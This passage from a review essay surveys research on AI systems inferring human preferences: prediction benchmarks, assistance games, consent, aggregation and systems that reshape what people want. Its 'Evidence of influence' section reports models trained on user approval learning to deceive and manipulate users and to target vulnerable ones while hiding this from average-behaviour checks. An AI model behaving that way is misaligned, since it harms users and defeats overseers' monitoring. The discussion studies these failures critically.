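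Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tested whether a model could predict what a person would do next, a test that is harder to pass with vague statements. They recorded 1,800 hours of phone use by 20 people over a month and trained the model on these records. The training needed no ratings because the researchers could compare each prediction with what the person then did, using a language model to score the match from 0 to 1.

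The model did 39 percent better than the best alternative, but only 17 percent of its predictions scored 0.5 or more, rising to 26 percent among those it was most confident about. Even 0.5 is a fairly lenient threshold. One prediction scored 0.52 because it correctly had someone moving from a cricket match to a research dashboard, although it missed their return to the match. When the researchers trained a model on several people and tested it on new ones, it did only 13 percent better than the best alternative.

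Even a system that predicted behaviour perfectly would not tell us what people want. The paper illustrates the prediction task with someone who snoozes an alarm three times and will probably snooze it again. An assistant that predicts this still doesn't know whether to turn the alarm off or make it louder.

### Conversations and diaries

People also reveal preferences when they talk to chatbots. In older tests they did so fairly openly, for example by rejecting documentaries from a list of suggestions. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) makes the task harder by including users who hint at a preference with a metaphor or a rhetorical question. Someone who asks "Who has three hours for a film?" probably wants a short one. The paper also includes users whose tastes change over several conversations because of events in their lives.

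Such hints are still difficult for models to use. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on a test whose answers depend on clues scattered through a long history. A small model with a specially trained memory scored 62.9, compared with 45.6 for GPT-5-Chat, a much larger model from 2025. With a history four times as long, the scores fell to 51.9 and 41.4.

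Many of these tests use simulated people, so the right answer is known, but this can also remove the hardest part of the problem. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), simulated users ask an agent for something without saying which tool it should use. Each user's true preference is a set of probabilities for choosing each tool. A program can recover these probabilities by counting the user's choices, because no simulated user habitually uses a tool they dislike.

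A system can also infer a preference correctly but apply it in the wrong situation. For example, a man who enjoys jokes may not want any in a letter of condolence. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) attributes such mistakes to a bias towards applying preferences when a model writes its answer. The paper compares asking a model to answer immediately with making it first decide whether the preference revealed in each past conversation should apply to the new request.

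Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, used real people. Forty-two participants kept logs of their meals, work, shopping and leisure for four to six weeks, then answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 language models to guess the answers. With four options, random guessing would get 25 percent right. The results were:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
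|---|---|
| Nothing about the person, average of all models | 35% |
| The full log, average of all models | 47% |
| The full log, best model | 55% |
| The log, a profile and a vague summary of the survey answers, best model | 73% |

The log helps more than adding a profile of the person, which raised the average by only 3.5 points. But language models invented about half of the events in each log to fill gaps, basing what those events revealed on information from the participant's survey answers. When the researchers removed the invented events for four of the models tested, accuracy from the log fell by 2 to 11 points. The 55 percent therefore probably overestimates what the best model could learn from real records.

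The benchmark has no human comparison. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than the person does. That is a reason to treat participants' answers as correct, but it would still be useful to know how a spouse or a stranger with the same log would score. Participants might also answer some questions differently a month later, in which case no method could reach 100 percent. An overall score also mixes easy questions with the ones that would best test whether a system can separate wants from lapses, which are those where people's answers contradict their habits. For example, a man might say he prefers light meals but log a pizza every night.

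The same study asked ten models, none of them among the newest, to label how participants felt in 123 moments as positive, negative or mixed. The best model was right 70 percent of the time. Several did no better than 63 percent, which a program would have scored by always answering "positive", because participants had described 78 of the moments in positive terms.

### How the systems compare

The systems make different assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and researchers have checked them against different things:

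| System | Assumed link from wants to actions | Checked against | Results on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | People engage with what they want to see | Users' ratings of tweets | Slightly better than the newest tweets overall, worse on politics |
| Two-self model | An impulsive self can override a reflective one | Mathematical examples | No test on users |
| PREDICT and PROSE | People write as they want to write | Invented preferences | Good on new texts of the same kinds |
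| General user models | Left to the language model | Users' verdicts on statements | No direct test |
| Next-action prediction | None needed | What people did next | 17% of predictions close |
| Models on JARVIS-Bench | Left to the language model | Survey answers | At most 55% from logs |

"Left to the language model" means that the system relies on whatever the model learned about people in training. This may be better than any simple formula, since a language model can account for procrastination and regret. But it makes the assumption hard to inspect. Readers can examine the planner in the Google Maps study and object to it, but nobody wrote down the rule for treating looking at recipes as a distraction. A different model might have classified it as a hobby.

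The tests also measure different things. A system that had learned only people's habits could predict their next actions very well, and one that had learned only how people like to describe themselves could do well on a survey. Doing well at both for the same people, including where their habits and answers disagreed, would be much better evidence that a system understood them.

### Agents with access to accounts

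Companies have begun to sell agents that act on guesses about what users want. *Introducing dots*, OpenAI's launch announcement of 29 September 2026, presents dots as always-on, proactive assistants. OpenAI promises that users can control them by setting access permissions and by reviewing and approving actions. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026), dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

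Someone can let a system read an account without agreeing to let it draw conclusions from what it reads. In the five-day trial of the screen-watching system, one participant was uncomfortable that it had saved inferences about sensitive topics. The system had treated this as acceptable because the participant had discussed the topics with other people. Another participant wanted the system to ask before relying on uncertain guesses.

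A proactive agent also has to judge when help is welcome. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten older models on 254 moments from people's logs. The person had wanted help in 111 of them. The best model scored 70.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed moments and unwanted offers. Offering help every time would have scored about 61. The models' reasons for offering help matched the person's own at most 40 percent of the time.

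Asking for approval prevents many mistakes, such as buying a suit for a wedding the user isn't going to. It is less useful against temptation. Suppose an agent notices that a woman orders a takeaway most Friday nights and wishes on Saturday that she had cooked. If it offers to place the order at eight on Friday, she will probably approve. If it asks on Thursday whether to buy vegetables for the next evening, she may approve that too. She gives both answers herself, but the agent largely determines which one it gets by choosing when to ask.

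## When such inferences could guide decisions

An agent that orders dinner for someone has to turn an uncertain estimate of her wants into an action. Take the woman who gets a takeaway most Friday nights and wishes on Saturday that she had cooked. Suppose the agent gives a 70 percent probability to the hypothesis that she prefers takeaways, and 30 percent to the hypothesis that she wants to cook but gives in. It can order the takeaway, buy vegetables or buy a ready-made stew, which have these values for her:

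| Action | If she prefers takeaways | If she wants to cook | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the takeaway | 10 | −10 | 4 | −10 |
| Buy vegetables | −6 | 8 | −1.8 | −6 |
| Buy the stew | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the average orders the takeaway, while one that guards against the worst case buys the stew, which isn't her favourite under either hypothesis. The agent could also ask her. If her answer would settle the question and the interruption loses her 1 point, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 8.4 points, more than twice the value of ordering straight away. With these numbers, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that she wants to cook is between 1 in 18 and 15 in 16. But if she agrees to whatever the agent suggests on a Friday evening, the agent learns nothing from her answer and has annoyed her by asking. If the agent left the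 decision to her, she would probably order the takeaway herself, so that option isn't neutral either.

Averaging has a weakness that more data won't fix. If we multiply both her rewards and the noise in her choices by ten under the second hypothesis, its predictions stay exactly the same. But the average for the takeaway falls to −23 and the average for vegetables rises to 19.8, so the agent buys vegetables without having learned anything. Someone has to decide how points under one hypothesis compare with points under another.

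An agent that guards against the worst case doesn't need to know how probable each hypothesis is, but it gives far-fetched hypotheses too much weight. If it considers it even barely possible that she has a dangerous allergy to the stew, the stew becomes the worst choice, however unlikely the allergy. If the agent considers every possible reward function, no plan can guarantee regret below half of the largest possible. This caution therefore helps only after someone has excluded the absurd hypotheses. Asking her can also fail, because an agent with the wrong model of how she plans may become confident in the wrong hypothesis and stop asking.

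### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, θ. These could be a recipe, a blueprint or a set of tests that a program has to pass. The aim is to find a pair of policies that maximises

J = E[Σ βᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)],

where β is the discount factor, s is the state, and a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions at each step *t*. The assistant needs no separate rule for when to ask, because it asks when the answer is likely to raise J by more than the interruption lowers it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that such games also remove an incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on the person's actual goal and not on whether the person approves of what it did.

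The person can also choose actions partly to inform the assistant. A builder might need either a red and a blue block or a red and a green one, and be able to fetch them in any order. If she starts with the red block, an assistant that assumes she is simply doing the job learns nothing about which pair she needs. If she starts with the blue block, and the assistant expects her to pick the more informative block, it knows her goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in a single step, while standard inference from behaviour cannot improve beyond a certain point. It works only if the person is trying to teach the assistant. The woman wasn't trying to teach anyone when she ordered her takeaways, so an assistant that assumed she was would see hints she never gave.

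*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which a person and an assistant both learn, and gives efficient algorithms for finding near-optimal policies. The algorithms prescribe how both should learn, but real people may not learn as prescribed.

Earlier tests of assistance games used small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one in an environment based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural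 network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search through possible moves then finds an action that does well on average across those predictions.

With a simulated builder, this assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

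These results depended on having a good model of the builder. Models that simply pursued the reward predicted people's actions badly and completed about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. The researchers chose a model that combines planning with imitation of real players, but they had only 18 recorded sessions from five people to train the imitation. The test also leaves out the hardest part of inferring preferences, because the players had a blueprint in front of them and nobody was tempted to build a different house and later regret it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by giving simulated users written tasks and having a language model judge whether the assistant completed them, but the woman with the takeaways has no written task to check.

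### Choices nobody has made yet

An inferred preference is most useful in a situation the person hasn't faced, which is also where a mistake is hardest to notice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an AI agent's past behaviour narrows down its possible choices in such situations. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see how much utility it gets, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the situations observed so far. The observer knows nothing else about how the agent thinks the world works.

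In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and B works for all of them while A works for half. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The old data don't show how the other 60 percent will respond to either treatment, because whatever caused their unhealthy blood pressure may also affect how well the treatments work. B could therefore work for anywhere between 40 and 100 percent of all patients, and A for between 20 and 80 percent. The system might believe either treatment is better, and its behaviour so far would not show which belief it holds.

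In this case, the observer can rule out A only if

P(B works and pressure is healthy) > P(A works and pressure is healthy) + P(pressure is unhealthy).

Here 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the test fails. If 80 percent of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and the treatments had worked equally well among them, 0.8 would exceed 0.4 + 0.2, and the observer could be sure the system would choose B. Behaviour is easier to predict when the new situation was already common in the old data. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

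The observer of a person is worse off, because a person's utility isn't visible. Bellot and colleagues show that if an agent pursues a hidden goal, and nobody knows how that goal relates to the measured one, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any future choice. People can also be wrong about the effects of their actions, even in familiar situations. But these bounds apply to an observer who knows only the data, and a doctor who understood how the drugs worked could predict much more.

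de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes using a different kind of background knowledge. Few people have ever shown by their actions that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Yet anyone can predict with confidence that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want one, because a scorpion threatens other things that the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. A system could similarly infer values from other values. In the paper's formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

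V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. The impact on another outcome *x* is the difference that *o* makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of *x*. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. If having flu is worth −50 points to her, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 percent to 2, being vaccinated is worth 0.08 × 50 = 4 points. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A simpler method might record only that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

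This should work well for disasters that threaten almost everything people care about. It works less well when people might value the new thing for its own sake. For example, two people who have agreed about everything so far might disagree about a pill that removes grief. The formula also relies on the person's beliefs, which the system has to infer too. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for a smoker who keeps smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless. It could help him get cigarettes, as he wants, or act on what he would want if he knew the facts.

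### Systems that change what people want

If an agent keeps ordering takeaways for someone who used to have them occasionally, she may come to want them every week. Her later choices will then seem to confirm the agent's original estimate of what she wanted.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind, and letting the system's actions change the state of mind as well as the world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown one at −100 points. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0 to the original Bob, the totals over three steps are:

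| Whose ratings count | Always showing them | Never showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement implicitly rely on what users want at each moment, because that is what clicks reflect. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closer to relying on what they want afterwards, because they rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Both methods can reward a system for turning a user into a conspiracy theorist.

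Using Bob's initial ratings avoids this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system would keep him one and push him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though his new ratings would give each step −10 points. Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. It would not show Bob conspiracy theories, since the first one loses 100 points, but it would still serve clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and damages trust only later.

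The paper compares eight objectives and finds problems with all of them. The most cautious allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this allows only doing nothing. We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a boy might hate his piano lessons and later be glad that someone made him go.

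Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using planner-reward pairs to test whether an action overrides a person's preferences. Given a pair that fits her, the action does so if it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret by her own reward function. A manipulative advertisement does this by making her buy something worth little to her, whereas an informative one leads her to something she likes. The test can even cover brain surgery that changes her behaviour, because her reward function stays the same and she only stops pursuing it.

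To use the test, an observer must already know which pair is right, because her behaviour fits equally well with a pair on which she was rational all along and wants different things after the surgery. The test also lacks a natural zero point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences too. An assistant could therefore use the test to justify taking decisions away from anyone who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

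They also show that a system that averages over hypotheses may override people even when it assigns a low probability to this being right. Suppose leaving a woman alone is worth 10 points to her. The system could instead give her a craving that is so easy to satisfy that the result is worth 100 points if the craving counts as one of her wants, and 9.5 points by her original wants if it doesn't. If the system assigns a 1 percent probability to the craving counting, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4 points on average. This is more than the 10 points for leaving her alone, so the system overrides her.

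### Evidence of influence

Williams and Carroll trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with the rest. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. The experiment shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation and deception, but it doesn't measure how often they would work on real people.

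Experiments with real people have found that talking to an AI can shift their preferences towards AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations became personal.

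Some of these people may have learned that the AI was better than they expected, much as a film subscriber finds out that she likes thrillers. Others may have acquired a new want, or lost some of their interest in talking to people. A system that learned from their later choices would treat all these changes as evidence that it was serving them well. Varying the AI's influence can help separate these explanations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) does this over 20 daily sessions by adjusting how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user.

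A system can also influence people through its own inferences. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities urging randomly chosen users to rest. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, their overall use rose by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The recommender had seldom shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it hadn't learned that they would watch such videos. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity videos.

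Luo and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of an existing preference, citing evidence that the effect varied between types of content and between users, which persuasion or novelty alone would not explain as well. But even if these users had always liked celebrity videos, they may not have wanted to be awake watching them at three in the morning. The recommender could have learned their tastes correctly while making it harder for them to do what they wanted.

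### Adding up different people's wants

Many decisions affect more than one person, so a system also needs a way to compare their wants. Maya and Tom share a flat, and Maya turns the thermostat to 22 degrees whenever Tom turns it to 18. Suppose their choices imply that Maya prefers the warmer setting by two noise units and Tom prefers the cooler setting by one unit. The system should follow Maya if a noise unit is worth the same for both of them. But as with the two tea drinkers in the office, their choices can't show whether it is.

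The system could instead give each person's best option a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. Maya and Tom would then tie, but so would someone who finds the cold slightly unpleasant and someone whom it makes ill. Choosing a scale is a decision about fairness, and behavioural data cannot determine which scale is fair.

The record also leaves out a third flatmate who never touches the thermostat. Benthall and Shekman therefore argue that designers should identify the people a system serves before making any technical decisions about it. Trustees already have a legal duty to be impartial among their beneficiaries. They needn't treat everyone equally, but they mustn't let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance people's interests. An assistant under that duty couldn't favour Maya for paying for the premium version, but it would still need some other basis for deciding how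 much her comfort matters compared with Tom's.

People who know how a system combines their wants can also exploit it, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among the problems with aggregating preferences. If the system averages the two settings, Maya can get her 22 degrees by turning the dial to 26. Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but only while people don't know that a system is learning from it. Some wants arguably shouldn't count, such as any wish Tom has to annoy Maya. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer people to agree on principles for resolving such conflicts, perhaps giving special weight to those who are worst off. In the flat, one such principle could be to keep the temperature above 19 degrees when anyone is ill.

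### Consent and the right to object

A person may not want anyone to infer her preferences, even correctly. Privacy law relies heavily on telling people how a company will use their data and asking them to agree. According to Benthall and Shekman, this can work badly because most people don't read what they sign online, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present its requests in a way that gets uninformed consent, even if nobody intended it to. In 2022, Belgium's data protection authority found that a standard way of collecting consent on websites violated European law. Researchers have also found widely used consent software collecting and sharing data even when users hadn't agreed.

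Inference makes informed consent harder still, because nobody knows in advance what a system will conclude. Someone who shares her emails so that an agent can arrange meetings may not expect it to infer that she is thinking of leaving her husband. Even consent to a specific action can lose its value over time. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that gains people's trust because trusting users are easier to assist. Those users then explicitly approve things they would never have approved without that relationship.

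Benthall and Shekman propose holding the operators of such systems to fiduciary duties. These duties exist for relationships in which one side has much more knowledge or power and no contract can cover everything that might happen. They let a client challenge an agent's conduct afterwards, even if the contract didn't mention it. The European Union's Data Governance Act applies similar principles to companies that manage people's data on their behalf. These companies must act in those people's best interests and may use the data only to provide the service.

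A right to object to inferences about wants would need to cover more than factual errors. If an agent records that a woman ordered thirty takeaways when she ordered twenty, she can correct it with receipts, but receipts can't disprove a record that she orders them out of weakness. A system that has already classified her as weak-willed could even treat her objection as further evidence of weakness. The right therefore gives her little protection unless her objection changes what the system does, however the system interprets the objection.

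But some people ask a system to ignore their later objections. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget this and help her order some. Always obeying her latest request would defeat the purpose of her first one, while always refusing would leave her unable to change her mind. One compromise would let her cancel the rule at any time, with effect from the next morning. This would protect her from a passing craving while leaving the final decision to her.

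### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. They criticise what they call *preferentist* assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that being rational means maximising expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of many people. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A man deciding whether to move abroad or stay near his ageing mother may have no fixed trade-off between the two until he has to choose. His choice doesn't reveal his reasons, which may not apply to the next decision.

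They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A waiter, for example, can know that a customer would order another bottle of wine and still refuse to serve her because she is drunk. A general-purpose AI assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, and more specialised systems would have standards of their own. People can discuss and revise a standard more easily than millions of inferred reward functions.

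A good assistant still has to know what people want. If a standard forbade an agent to exploit temptation, the agent would have to work out whether this woman's takeaway is a temptation or a treat. People negotiating a standard will also want to know how it would affect them, which depends partly on their preferences. Standards can limit what a system does with its inferences and can settle some conflicts without any inference, but systems will still need to make some inferences.

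Spizzirri objects to any fixed target, including the reward function that an assistance game assumes people have. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights is correct. A system can keep these values separate in its calculations, but any action it chooses implies some weighting. Values can also change their meaning as AI changes the world. Transparency might once have meant giving a clear explanation, but that isn't enough when a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Spizzirri doesn't reject written standards or learned preferences altogether, but argues that they become dangerous when they stop changing in response to what they govern.

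The argument from Berlin shows at most that no weighting is uniquely right. Some weightings can still be clearly wrong, and people often have to balance liberty against equality without a formula. The point about change is harder to answer, because an assistance game lets the system keep learning about θ only within the set of possible goals its designers gave it.

### Widening people's options

A system could also try to help people without inferring their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI agents should increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever their actual goals are. They measure a person's power as

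W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they had it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. (The exponent can be another number above 1.) Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to make the results of people's choices more reliable. It also assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which gives it a reason to make binding promises.

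This avoids some of the difficulty of comparing Maya with Tom, because each V is a probability between 0 and 1, so nobody can outweigh everyone else by having very intense wants. To discourage the agent from concentrating power among a few people, Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^(−W) and add up the scores. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers their score from −0.5 to −1. If another person already had one such choice, their score would rise by less than 0.5 however much power the agent gave them, so the agent wouldn't make the trade.

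But the measure doesn't reflect how much each goal matters. A woman who can choose among 1,000 jams and get the one she picks has about 10 bits of power if each jam counts as a separate goal. If her only choice is between staying with a violent husband and leaving him, she has 1 bit. The designers would have to decide how finely to divide the goals, which brings back the judgements about value that the method was meant to avoid. Some people also want fewer options, such as a party guest who hopes someone will take away the potato chips.

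The method can handle some cases of this kind because it takes people's habits into account. Suppose the woman with the takeaways would always get one when she wanted one, but would manage to cook only 30 percent of the time when she wanted to. Her power over dinner is log₂(1 + 0.3²) = 0.12 bits. Deleting her takeaway app would ensure that she cooked but reduce her power to 0. A lock she could set on Thursdays might raise her chance of cooking when she wanted to to 90 percent, while still letting her order when she preferred a takeaway. Her power would then be log₂(1 + 0.9²) = 0.86 bits, so the agent would offer her the lock without needing to know which dinner she wants. It would still need the figures of 30 and 90 percent, which describe how she would behave if she wanted to cook, and her record of takeaways doesn't show whether she has ever wanted to.
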